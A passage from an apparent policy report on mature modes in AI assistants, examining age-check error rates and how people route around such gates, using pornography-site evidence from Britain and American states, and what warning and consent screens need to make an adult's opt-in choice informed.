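The result depends on how many minors want the mode, which nobody has measured for an assistant. Biometric Update reports that in Ofcom's research, about 8% of British children online tried to access pornography. If 8% of minors attempted the check instead of 20%, the stricter threshold would let in 240 of them, and their share of the passed accounts would fall to about 0.4%. But the minors who try are probably older than average. If all 20,000 were 17, 1,340 would pass at Yoti's rate for that age, making up about 2% of the passed accounts.

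Most of the blocked adults would want a second way to prove their age, such as an ID check, but the minors who failed would get one too. At the stricter threshold, 19,400 of the interested minors fail the selfie check. If 5% of them then passed with someone else's document, another 970 would get in, more than got in through the selfie check. A second check that people take only after failing the first lets in more adults, but it can't reduce the number of minors who get in and will usually increase it.

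### An account that nobody has flagged

An age check can let people in unless they seem underage, like a pub that throws out anyone who looks 14, or it can require everyone to show that they are old enough, like a pub that asks every customer for ID.

Age prediction looks for signs that a user is under 18 and leaves the user in the adult version if it finds too few. OpenAI does not show the "Verify age" button in the settings to accounts it counts as 18 or older. Most adults on ChatGPT have therefore probably never proved their age, nor have minors whom the system missed.

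This arrangement makes some sense for its current purpose. Asking hundreds of millions of people for ID so that teenagers get break reminders would be excessive, and a teenager whom the system misses still gets a chatbot that is supposed to refuse requests for erotica. A mature mode removes that second protection, so users should have to prove they are adults to use it.

If the system missed 12% of minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults (the second rate is invented), 12,000 minors and 855,000 adults in the example above would remain unflagged. Nearly 99% of unflagged accounts would then belong to adults, but most of that certainty comes from the user base, which was 90% adult before the system flagged anyone. The figure also applies to an average unflagged account, not to one whose holder has just looked for sexual content. On a service the size of ChatGPT, the remaining 1% or so would be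 a very large number of children.

New accounts are also hard to assess because they have no behaviour to judge. For that reason, Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rejects age inference, the regulator's term for methods such as OpenAI's, as a way of keeping children off a service. An assistant could partly avoid this problem by withholding the mature mode until an account has some history. Even then, months of use without any detected signs of a child would not prove that the user was an adult.

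OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it lacks information or confidence about someone's age. Applied strictly, that rule would come close to requiring adults to prove their age. But Common Sense Media's test accounts stayed in the adult version even after the testers claimed to be 13. Either the system had classified these users as adults with high confidence, or OpenAI applies the default less strictly than its description suggests.

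Age prediction could still be useful alongside a proper check. A company could run it on every account to decide who gets ordinary teen protections, and ask for proof of age only when someone tries to turn on the mature mode. If the mode is off by default, most adults would never be asked. This approach is stricter than what OpenAI reportedly planned.

### One check, several people

Every method described here assesses a person's age at one moment and then applies the result to an account. If a mother passes an ID check on the family laptop and stays logged in, her 13-year-old can use her verified adult account without bypassing the check or even knowing there was one.

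OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once she has verified it, which makes it harder to catch a minor who takes over an adult's account. OpenAI treats this as a benefit for people who don't want the company guessing about them, which is a reasonable preference. But if a verified user's son later starts asking about his maths homework on her account, the age prediction that might have flagged the change is no longer running. A 16-year-old whom Persona's selfie check mistakes for an adult is also exempt from later predictions.

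A service could ask for a new selfie each time someone opened the mature mode. This would catch more minors using an adult's account, but each check could also mistake a young-looking adult for a minor. A PIN on the mode would be less trouble, and it would let a parent keep a child out as long as the child couldn't guess it.

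## Whom does a demanding gate put off, and where do they go?

Error rates for age checks cover only the people who take them. Someone who closes the app when asked for a passport photo isn't counted as a false rejection, even though the check kept her out.

A strict gate turns away minors, as intended. It also turns away adults who fail the check, often because they look young or have no valid document. Other adults could pass easily but won't hand over a face scan or an ID. Our 41-year-old novelist would probably pass a selfie check, but she may not want to let a company she has never heard of hold her picture just so she can get explicit love scenes.

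People in all these groups may go without, or they may move to another service or find another route, which is called displacement. The best evidence on displacement comes from pornography sites, not assistants.

### Adults who could pass but won't

Refusal may be especially common for sexual content because many people want to keep even a legal interest in it private. In Britain, 52% of people who use online pornography say they always use a private browsing window for it, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). To pass an ID check, these people would have to link their name and face to the visit.

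Ofcom also surveyed people who had given up pornography sites because of concerns about proving their age. About three quarters didn't want to share personal information with such sites, a similar share feared it wouldn't be protected, and 71% didn't trust the outside companies that run the checks. In a separate study, one participant said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". The percentages describe people who had already refused, so they show why those people refused but not how common refusal is.

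Many people accept age checks. Users completed over 69 million checks between July and December 2025 on 32 services that Ofcom examined, although one person can complete several.

The method of checking age seems to matter too. One pornography provider offered five methods, none of which estimated age from a face. Users completed 55% of checks with an email address, which software used to estimate their age, and 24% through their mobile network. An adult who refuses to upload her passport might therefore agree to a check that needs no picture.

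### What happened when American states required checks

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of adult content to verify their users' ages, and other states followed. Pornhub, one of the two largest pornography sites, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone in nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos, the other large site, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

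Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used this difference to study where people went. Their Google Trends data shows how popular a search term is in each state relative to its peak. They used the states without such laws to predict what people in each affected state would have searched for if nothing had changed, then compared this with people's actual searches.

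They registered their hypotheses publicly in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. But they had already seen Louisiana's figures by then, and they later cut their list of search terms to four. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches changed as follows:

- "Pornhub" fell by 51%.
- "XVideos" rose by 48.1%.
- "VPN" rose by 23.6%. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another state or country.
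- "Porn" rose by 4.3%.

The rise in XVideos searches made up for nearly a third of the fall in Pornhub searches. The percentage changes were similar in size, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If 300 people had searched for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, the new numbers would have been 147 and 148, and the total would have fallen from 400 to 295. These two sites make up only about 40% of the market, so some of the missing searches may have gone to other sites.

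The results held up in most of the 3,200 alternative calculations, and the published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same main figures. A bigger problem is that Google Trends places people by their apparent location, so if someone in Texas searches for Pornhub through a VPN server in California, the search counts as Californian. The 51% drop therefore includes people who had only hidden their location.

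Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana but required an age check, which told the site only that a visitor was over 18. Searches for Pornhub there still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, roughly the same as the average across all the states, most of which Pornhub had left. This is only one state, but it suggests that a fairly private check can put people off almost as much as the site's withdrawal.

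### Following people instead of searches

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had better data, from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices carried tracking software from Comscore, a market research company. The software recorded time on each website between 2022 and 2024, even when a VPN was on, and Comscore knew which state each person lived in. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it hadn't.

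The table shows what happened to the time that people had been spending on the 25 most popular adult sites.

| What happened to the time | Share of all hours | Share of hours on sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there | About 50% | Not applicable |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through a VPN | About 30% | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | About 10% | 21% |
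| Stopped | About 10% | 21% |

Half of the viewing, shown in the top row, was on sites that ignored the law and had no gate. Their users had no reason to move, so this viewing isn't displacement.

VPNs account for much more of the remaining time than the search data suggest, but this is an inference, because Comscore does not record whether a VPN is on. The researchers saw people in blocked states still spending time on Pornhub and reasonably concluded that most of them must be using a VPN. Comscore also misses private browsing windows, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, whereas Pornhub says about 92% of its American visits come from phones.

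Everyone on the panel was an adult, so the study can't show what minors did. Brown and colleagues found two indirect clues, which point in opposite directions. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in households without, which might mean that children using the family computer gave up.

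### Britain since July 2025

Britain's rules apply nationwide and have some enforcement. Since 25 July 2025 pornography sites have had to use strict age checks, and by July 2026 all ten of the most popular sites had them. Ofcom, using estimates from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb, reported that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Pornhub claimed a 77% drop in British visitors. The BBC could not verify this, but its article *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* notes that Google searches for the site had fallen by almost half.

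VPN use rose at the same time and, on Ofcom's latest estimates, has stayed higher. Those estimates put daily users at 1.2 million before the rules and 2.2 million in the latest data. They come from another supplier and replaced Ofcom's earlier figures in July 2026. The earlier figures had suggested that the rise was largely temporary. Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* reports that they showed daily users rising from about 650,000 to 1.5 million by mid-August 2025, then falling to around 900,000 in November.

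Neither set of figures shows why people use a VPN. The traffic data also doesn't count anyone already connected to one before opening a pornography site, so some of the missing third may still be visiting.

Some visitors moved to sites without checks. Of 17 such sites that Ofcom followed, ten gained traffic, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. But average traffic across the group stayed broadly stable, so most of the people who left can't have gone to these sites. The others may have gone to sites outside Ofcom's sample, turned on a VPN or watched less.

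*Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), from the child-protection charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation, reports a poll in which 45% of British pornography users said they had visited sites without age checks. They wanted to avoid entering personal information, according to STV News' *45% of porn users have accessed sites without age checks since July*. In the same poll, 47% said they had cut down, and 29% had used a VPN to get past a check, according to ISPreview's *Survey Warns a Third of UK Adults Use VPNs to Bypass Internet* (2026). These groups overlap, since someone can verify her age on one site, avoid the check on another and still watch less overall.

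### Where the children went

Traffic counts do not show anyone's age, so Ofcom tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) reports that 8% of them visited a pornography site in a month. Half of these children reached only sites with age checks. Nearly two thirds of all visits lasted less than ten seconds, which probably means many children left when they met the age check.

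Some of them kept looking, and about 4% of the children reached sites with no check, where they most likely saw pornography. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub in an earlier round of the study, for 26 minutes in a month. After the checks came in, he spent an hour on 25 different sites, nearly half of it on a single site without a check. He and four others visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before.

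Five children are far too few to generalise from. The tracking software also switched off when a child turned on a personal VPN on an iPhone or iPad, so the study could not record what the child did while using it. In a separate Ofcom survey, about 5% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though others may have done so without admitting it.

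### The privacy cost

People who worry about uploading an ID can cite a breach at 5CA, a company that handled customer service for the chat platform Discord. Discord disclosed the breach in October 2025. According to Ofcom's report, it may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs.

5CA used the photos to review appeals about age. The breach therefore affected people who had appealed, probably including adults whom a check had wrongly rejected. These adults may have to hand over a more sensitive document than other users do to correct the mistake.

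*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 16 US states that explicitly require age checks based on government ID, and warns that this raises the risk of data breaches and discourages adults from lawful expression.

Companies can reduce the risk by, for example, estimating age on the user's phone, which analyses the face and sends the service only a result. Two social media companies told Ofcom that they do this and that the image never reaches a remote server. The result may include whether the user passed, when, and by which method.

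Companies can also delete the data quickly. One pornography service told Ofcom that its facial-estimation process keeps face images and identity documents for no more than an hour. A social media company usually keeps data for 72 hours, with a limit of 30 days. Persona keeps ChatGPT users' data for seven days. Quick deletion limits how much a thief can find at any one time, but users have to trust that it happens. One social media company told Ofcom that it could not have verified outside providers' privacy claims, and an ordinary user is even less able to.

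A reusable age token is digital proof of age that a person gets once and can show to many services. The company that issues it checks her passport, and each service learns only that she is over 18. She avoids uploading her passport to each service, but she still has to trust the issuer, which may be able to see where she uses the token.

Few people have used reusable age checks so far. Twelve of the pornography services that Ofcom studied offered digital identity services, some of them reusable, but these accounted for only 2% of completed checks. One provider dropped the option after a week because the process was long and users abandoned it. A reusable token saves effort only from the second use onwards, so it offers no advantage to someone who just wants to get into one site.

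### What carries over to assistants

VPNs would probably matter less for assistants. They get people past gates that depend on location, such as Pornhub's block on a whole state, but they wouldn't help if an assistant required proof of age for every account worldwide. People who would have used a VPN would have to pass the check, go elsewhere or stop.

Leaving an assistant is also harder in some ways than leaving a pornography site. A Pornhub user can open XVideos in seconds and find much the same thing. If our novelist leaves her chatbot, she may lose her conversations about a half-finished book, and the next chatbot may write worse prose. But an assistant's age check could feel more intrusive than a pornography site's, because the assistant holds her writing rather than just a viewing history. She may mind less if she subscribes, since the company already has her payment details.

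Someone put off by a demanding gate has several other places to go. Grok accepted an adult birth date without checking it, at least in tests up to January 2026. Companion apps offer a chatbot in the role of a friend or partner, and some allow sexual conversation.

She could also run an open-weight model, a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to download. On her own computer, she would need no account or age check, no company would store her chats, and she could look for a version that someone has retrained to refuse less. This may suit someone who left over privacy better than the original service did. It takes a reasonably powerful machine and some patience, but a fifteen-year-old with a gaming PC could do it too.

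The evidence from Grok about such moves is anecdotal. The reports on X's paywall don't give the number of people who switched to the free standalone app. The users who reportedly took pornographic requests to Grok's coding model seem to have done so to save money, not to avoid an age check.

### Does displacement defeat the gate?

In the American panel, about 90% of the time spent on adult sites continued after the state laws took effect, and some of it moved to sites with fewer controls. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so the laws may do more to obstruct adults than to stop minors. But its analysis relies on Google Trends, which can't distinguish adults from minors.

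On an optimistic reading, a gate still stops people who aren't trying very hard to get past it. Ofcom's tracking fits this, since half of the children who visited pornography sites reached only ones with age checks. Christian Institute's *Children’s tsar* reports that, before the British rules took effect, England's Children's Commissioner found children were increasingly likely to come across pornography by accident. A child who meets an age check this way is unlikely to install a VPN.

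Both can be true, because total viewing time and the number of visitors can fall by different amounts. Suppose ten people each spend nine hours a month on a site, and another 90 spend ten hours in total. If a gate stops all 90 casual visitors and none of the heavy ones, the site loses 90% of its visitors but only 10% of its viewing time. Viewing time would also fall by 10% if everyone cut down by a tenth and nobody stopped. These numbers are invented, but real viewing is this uneven. Among devices in the American panel that had visited any adult site, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds.

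The optimistic reading is weaker for an assistant whose mature mode is off by default, since few people would reach the gate by accident. The gate mainly has to stop the fifteen-year-old who has found the switch. He might give up at the selfie check or download a companion app instead. The pornography studies don't show which, because Ofcom's tracking stops at age 14 and the American panel starts at 18.

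A company such as xAI could partly answer this question from its own records by counting how many users open the setting, start the check, and abandon, fail or pass it, for each method on offer. If it introduced the check to randomly chosen groups of accounts at different times, it could also see how many people stopped using the assistant because of the check.

To learn where people go when a gate puts them off, researchers would need to follow the same people, including 15- to 17-year-olds, across services before and after the gate is introduced, and record their use of companion apps and locally run models. If most of the teenagers who met the gate were having sexual conversations with another chatbot a month later, the gate would have failed because they had simply moved elsewhere. If most had stopped and only a determined few had moved, it would have worked for the majority, even if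 those few kept the total hours of such conversations almost as high as before.

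## Do warnings and confirmation screens make the choice informed?

An adult who passes the age check still has to decide whether she wants the mode. Most products show her a short warning with a button under it. When she taps the button, the company has a record that she agreed, but she may not have understood what she was agreeing to.

### Five conditions for an informed choice

Medical researchers have worried about this problem for decades, because patients often sign forms they don't understand. The Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to research on human subjects by an American government commission, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It also warns that people choose badly when they have too little time to think, and it asks researchers to tell subjects that they can withdraw at any time. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp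 argue that a person authorises something only if she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing and isn't under anyone's control.

For a mature mode, this gives five conditions:

1. The provider tells the user the relevant facts.
2. She understands them.
3. The design doesn't steer her towards an answer.
4. She decides at a calm moment.
5. She can easily reverse the decision.

A provider has to meet all five of these conditions, but it can use a much simpler process than a hospital running a drug trial, because less is at stake in an explicit love scene. Grok's "Spicy" option failed the first condition because its name was vague, and its preselected birth year failed the third.

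Nobody appears to have tested an assistant's opt-in screen against conditions like these. The experiments below come from Instagram, video games, cookie notices and other settings.

### What people do at a warning screen

Instagram blurs some graphic images behind a warning that users can tap to see the picture. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2022) asked people in one study whether they would want to uncover a blurred image, and in a second study gave people the choice to do it. Between 80% and 85% wanted to uncover the image or did so. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered, although they are the users the screens are supposed to help.

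Many people who uncover one unpleasant picture go on to uncover more. In *A nervous wait* (2023), a later paper from the same research group, 263 American adults spent five minutes with an imitation Instagram feed in which screens covered all the unpleasant pictures. They uncovered 71% of the screened pictures on average, 52% uncovered every one they came to, and only about 5% left them all covered. The wording of the warning made no difference. Half the participants saw a warning about "graphic or violent content", and half saw an older one about content that some people may find "offensive or disturbing".

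The researchers had already excluded 34 people who thought the task required them to uncover the pictures. But the remaining participants were paid volunteers with nothing else to do for five minutes, so they may have been more willing to look than someone scrolling in everyday life.

*Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) reports a similar result outside the laboratory. For a week, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary of when they saw a trigger warning (a notice that upsetting material follows) and what they did next. Nearly 90% of those who saw one went on to view the content, mostly out of curiosity. Again, people with more symptoms of anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress were no more likely than others to avoid the content.

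Warnings clearly don't keep many people away, but that isn't the purpose of informed consent. If our novelist reads that a mode writes explicit sex scenes and turns it on because she wants them, the warning has informed her choice. So we can't tell from the 85% figure alone whether the choice was informed.

Changing how much the screen reveals gives a better clue to whether the choice is informed. In *Beyond the blur*, a doctoral thesis on Instagram's warning screens, Simister (2024) found that the reason people endorsed most strongly for uncovering pictures was to see what they were. She then added brief descriptions to some screens. People uncovered pictures least often when the screen described them, and most often with Instagram's usual wording, which gives no description.

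Some of the people who tapped through the vague screens would therefore have decided differently if they had known what was underneath. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 people uncover a picture behind a vague warning, and 60 of 100 similar people uncover it when the warning describes the picture. Then at least 20 of the first 80, or a quarter, tapped only because they didn't know what they would see.

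The maker of an assistant could run the same comparison on its own mature mode by randomly showing half its users a vague label and the other half a proper description. If far fewer people opt in after reading the description, many of those who opted in under the label weren't making an informed choice.

### Do warnings prepare people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled twelve studies and found no sign that a warning helps people brace themselves for something they are going to look at anyway. The effect sizes in the table come from Life in Mind's Australian summary of the same title, which is based on a 2022 draft. The numbers of studies come from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. Effects are in standard deviations.

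| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding it | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding it | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

An effect of 0.43 means that the average person who got a warning felt worse beforehand than about two thirds of those who didn't. Afterwards, the two groups felt equally bad on average. *A nervous wait* similarly found that people's anxiety rose after they saw Instagram's warning screens, whether or not they then saw the pictures.

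Results on avoidance varied somewhat across the studies behind the average. In one study, according to the British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?*, participants chose between articles with and without trigger warnings and were more likely to pick the ones with warnings.

These results apply only loosely to a mature mode. The studies concerned warnings about material that might revive bad memories. *Trigger warnings*, from The Mental Elf, points out that the researchers left out general notices such as film ratings. Most participants were Western adults, and most studies measured their reactions within a single session. People who turn on an erotic mode are usually looking forward to it. They don't need to brace themselves, and a notice that assumes they do will probably seem silly to them.

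The third row does apply, though. If an opt-in screen warns only of "mature content", we shouldn't expect it to deter many people who would be better off without the mode.

Giving people more information doesn't seem to upset them more. Simister found that brief descriptions on sensitive-content screens left people no more anxious about the screen and no more distressed by the picture behind it. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) reports the same result, though most participants still uncovered the picture. Willems and colleagues tested the wording of trigger warnings and concluded that a brief warning without specifics "may be counterproductive", according to PsyPost's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*. They couldn't tell how carefully people had read the warnings, which is a problem for every kind of notice.

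### Can a label work as an advertisement?

A label such as "18+" might attract the people it is meant to keep out. Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues in Amsterdam had 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 read descriptions of twelve video games with different age labels. The more restrictive the label, the more they wanted to play the game, according to a Reuters Health report carried by Fox News. This was true of the seven-year-olds as well as the teenagers. Labels for violent content also made games more attractive, particularly to boys, according to HealthDay.

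Psychologists call the added appeal of restricted content the forbidden fruit effect. A meta-analysis by Bushman and Cantor found that it was small for children and adolescents, averaging 0.21 standard deviations. It averaged 0.25 for males of all ages and practically zero for females.

Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, suspected that the design of earlier experiments was producing the effect. Participants had usually read a short description of a film or game they couldn't see, next to a very prominent label, which in one study was in bold capitals between asterisks. Gosselt and colleagues instead showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real DVDs and games, with the age and content symbols at their normal size, and asked how appealing each one looked.

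The effect of the age labels disappeared. On a ten-point scale, covers averaged 6.00 with no age label, 6.02 with a label the pupil was old enough for and 6.01 with one the pupil was too young for. Symbols for violence, sex and bad language made no difference to 13- to 15-year-olds and slightly put off 9- to 11-year-olds, whose average fell from 6.45 to 6.12. Even pupils who scored high on rebelliousness and thrill-seeking were not drawn to the labels. Either the covers gave pupils so much information that the symbols hardly mattered, or many pupils didn't notice the symbols.

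A smaller experiment, *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011), complicates this. Decock and Van Looy also used realistic covers, and had 20 minors and 21 adults choose between pairs of them for games that didn't exist. Minors picked a cover more often when it had a warning label, by about 1.4 choices out of 20. The labels made no difference to adults' choices. With 41 participants, this is weak evidence against Gosselt's study of 657, but it came from actual choices between products, and the labels may have stood out more on the front of an unfamiliar game.

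A teenager who finds a switch for a mature mode marked "NSFW" or "18+" sees only the label, with no cover, plot or sample. His situation is much closer to the experiments that found an attraction than to choosing from a shelf of DVDs. The label's appeal probably still has little effect compared with what his friends tell him. A provider can reduce that appeal with little effort by describing the mode in ordinary words. In a 2006 experiment on violent television programmes, which Decock and Van Looy summarise, Bushman found that warning labels made the programmes more attractive than labels that only gave information did.

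### What people do at a consent screen

If a provider put all the facts in its terms of service, hardly anyone would read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a social network they had invented. About three quarters used a quick sign-up option that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of just over a minute on a text that would take about half an hour to read. About 98% missed a clause in the terms that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

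The students may have been acting sensibly, since reading every policy would take far too long and they couldn't have negotiated the terms anyway. But a company that discloses only on page nine that it keeps sexual chats can't reasonably claim that its users knew.

People do see short consent screens, but the design can determine what they choose. Utz and colleagues, in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), varied the cookie notices that more than 80,000 visitors saw on a German website. Highlighting the "accept" button or ticking boxes in advance made many more people agree to tracking. With boxes that started empty, fewer than one visitor in a thousand would agree to every kind of cookie. Because the extra agreement depended on the design of the notice, it is hard to describe as a decision about privacy.

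Luguri and Strahilevitz tested stronger pressure in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a fictitious identity-theft protection plan. When people could simply accept or decline, about 11% accepted. A mild version labelled acceptance as "recommended" and made people who declined give a reason, and about 26% accepted. An aggressive version made people go through several more screens before they could decline, and about 42% accepted.

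The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version more than doubled acceptance with little backlash. It also worked better on people with less education. A company that wants more users in its mature mode would therefore be tempted to use the mild version. Few users would complain about a bright "Turn on" button next to a grey "Not now", and the company could cite high uptake as proof that people wanted the mode.

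Both experiments concerned things that most people consider a nuisance. People have stronger feelings about sexual content, so a highlighted button may influence their choice less. It would still influence some of those who don't care much, who are the people a default-off switch protects best.

### Deciding in the middle of a conversation

The timing of a warning affects how well a user can weigh it, even if the facts on the screen are the same. Someone who turns the mode on in the settings on a quiet morning is better placed to consider those facts than someone half an hour into a flirtatious roleplay when the assistant breaks off and offers a button to continue.

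The usual evidence for this is *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), in which Ariely and Loewenstein asked male students in California to predict their own sexual behaviour. Some answered in an ordinary state and others while masturbating to erotic pictures. The aroused men rated more activities as appealing and said they were more willing to take risks. When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, they averaged 69 out of 100, compared with 88 for the others.

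The study had only 35 participants, all men at one university, and they answered hypothetical questions, none of them about privacy or content settings. They were probably much more aroused than the average chatbot user at an opt-in prompt. The finding is plausible, but designers can't use it to estimate how much a mid-conversation prompt distorts the choice.

The prompt also has an advantage over a settings menu, which offers the novelist only an abstract category. When the chatbot declines to write her sex scene, she knows exactly what she is missing. She is also more likely to be annoyed than aroused. Hiding the option so that she decides calmly would mostly waste her time.

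One compromise is to let the assistant mention the setting during a conversation but apply any change only to new conversations. ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting may already work this way, though OpenAI doesn't describe the delay as a cooling-off period. The user can start a new chat immediately, but she has to leave the current scene to do it. That short break seems enough for explicit prose. A provider could reasonably ask for a longer wait before someone starts a sexual relationship with an AI companion that will remember it.

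Instagram's Sensitive Content Control lets users decide in advance. When it was introduced, users could choose in their settings to see more sensitive posts, fewer, or the default amount. According to Facebook's *Introducing Sensitive Content Control* (2021), they could change this choice at any time, but under-18s couldn't choose to see more. A user who has chosen once doesn't have to rely on willpower every time a blurred picture appears.

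### What a user would need to know

"Mature content" describes a category. The user needs to know about the product, and at least five facts about it could change her decision.

An adult mode may allow explicit writing only when the user asks for it, or it may make the assistant flirt without being asked. It may cover text alone or also images and voice. OpenAI's planned mode and Grok's existing one differ on this.

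Refusals surprised some Grok subscribers. To avoid this, a provider can give a few clear examples of what stays blocked without publishing every rule.

Sexual chats can reveal a person's orientation, fantasies and affairs, and the age check may have tied their account to a passport. Deleting the ID afterwards doesn't erase the conversations. Users can also lose control of chats they had deleted or thought were private. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because pressing "share" created a public web page. The same year, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. A provider therefore shouldn't promise that deleted chats are permanently erased.

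*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use, and the study was not about sexual chats. It justifies warning people that users can become attached, but not that the mode will make them lonely.

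An informed choice includes knowing whether the provider can take the mode away, as happened to users of Replika, a companion app. Its maker, Luka, sold a paid version in which the companion could be a romantic partner, and had advertised the app's racier content. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. Within days, companions around the world began refusing erotic roleplay. Users described partners who had turned cold, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

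In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) used forum posts and experiments to study how users reacted when the app withdrew its sexual mode. Many users felt that their companion had become a different person, and those who did were more likely to mourn the old one and think less of the new one. Withdrawing a sexual mode can therefore hurt some people far more than removing a filter from a photo app would. The study doesn't show how common this grief was, because people who post on a forum about their companion are probably more attached than the average user.

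The episode also complicates the fifth condition. Although Luka's users could turn the feature off at any time, they couldn't undo their attachment, and they had no say when the company changed its mind.

### A sample notice

Here is how a notice might read for an imaginary assistant whose mature mode covers only text:

> **Mature mode**
>
> The assistant will write explicit sex scenes and play sexual roles when you ask. It still refuses sexual content about children or real people, and it sometimes refuses things we allow.
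>
> We store these chats like your others. Our staff may read some of them to check for abuse. If you delete a chat, we normally erase it within 30 days, unless a court orders us to keep it.
>
> Some people become attached to a character. We may change or remove this mode, and your characters may then behave differently.
>
> You can turn this off at any time in Settings. That does not delete your chats.
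>
> **Leave off** | **Turn on**

It runs to a little over 100 words, which most adults could read in about half a minute.

The notice covers the main facts, so it does reasonably well on the first condition. It leaves out others, such as whether the company uses the chats to train its models, and "some people become attached" is vague because nobody knows how many do. Adding a paragraph on each point would make the notice more complete, but people would be less likely to read it.

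No wording can guarantee the second condition. The company would have to test the notice by showing it to a sample of users and asking, for example, whether turning the mode off deletes their chats. If a third answered incorrectly, the company should rewrite the sentence. Making every user pass a quiz would be tiresome, but one question might be worthwhile for a companion that remembers everything.

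The two buttons should have the same size and colour, with neither selected in advance, so that the design doesn't steer the user. The company could still steer the user by advertising the mode in every refusal, or by asking again each week until the user gives in.

The fourth condition depends on where the notice appears, which its wording can't change. The notice would do well in the settings menu. But half a minute of reading would feel very long in the middle of a sex scene, and most people would skip to the button.

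The notice does best on reversal, provided that the off switch is as easy to find as the on switch. Many people will leave the mode on because it is already on, as they do with other defaults, so the company could switch it off after a few months without use. Turning the mode off doesn't reverse everything, nor does the notice say that it does. A record of the user's chats remains, and she may miss a companion she talked to.

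### Does an adult need a briefing at all?

One argument against special warnings is that a mature mode is legal entertainment, like the erotic novels adults buy without being briefed first. Customers would rightly feel insulted if a bookseller warned them about growing too attached to a fictional character. On this view, a special notice treats ordinary sexual interest as a health problem and slows down people who already know what they want.

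This is mostly right for our novelist. She wants a chapter of explicit prose, which she will read, edit and close. A sentence on what the mode does and another on how the company stores her drafts would be enough.

The argument is weaker for an AI companion. A user can't read reviews of the conversations she is about to have, as she could of a film. The companion may also remember what she tells it, and the company that owns it can change its personality overnight. Someone who has enjoyed erotic novels for thirty years may have no experience of any of this.

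The value of a warning about attachment depends largely on whether AI sexual companions make people dependent, and there is little evidence that they do. If they don't, the warning will worry some users needlessly, as trigger warnings seem to, though a single calm sentence would do little harm.

The other facts don't depend on that research. How long a company keeps a chat, who may read it and whether the mode might disappear are terms of the deal, like the price. Telling an adult about them leaves her just as free to turn the mode on. If OpenAI wants to "treat adult users like adults", as Altman put it, it should assume they can handle this information. The objection to paternalism applies much more strongly to a provider that refuses to offer the mode, or makes an adult wait a week for it, than to one that takes half a minute to explain it.

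### Why a user can't consent for someone else

All of this concerns risks to the user herself, who can decide to risk her own privacy or peace of mind. But when she uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a nude version, most of the harm falls on the colleague, who hasn't agreed to anything.

Even if a perfect notice told the user exactly what the mode does, and she decided calmly and could easily switch it off, she would have no authority to consent on the colleague's behalf. Deleting the picture later might not help either, because someone may have copied it. The same applies to an explicit story about a named neighbour, although people may be less likely to mistake a story for a record of real events.

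A provider could ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo agrees. Like a self-declared age, this relies on the honesty of the person with the most reason to lie. It might make a few people hesitate, and it would help the company blame the user afterwards, but the person in the photo would not benefit.

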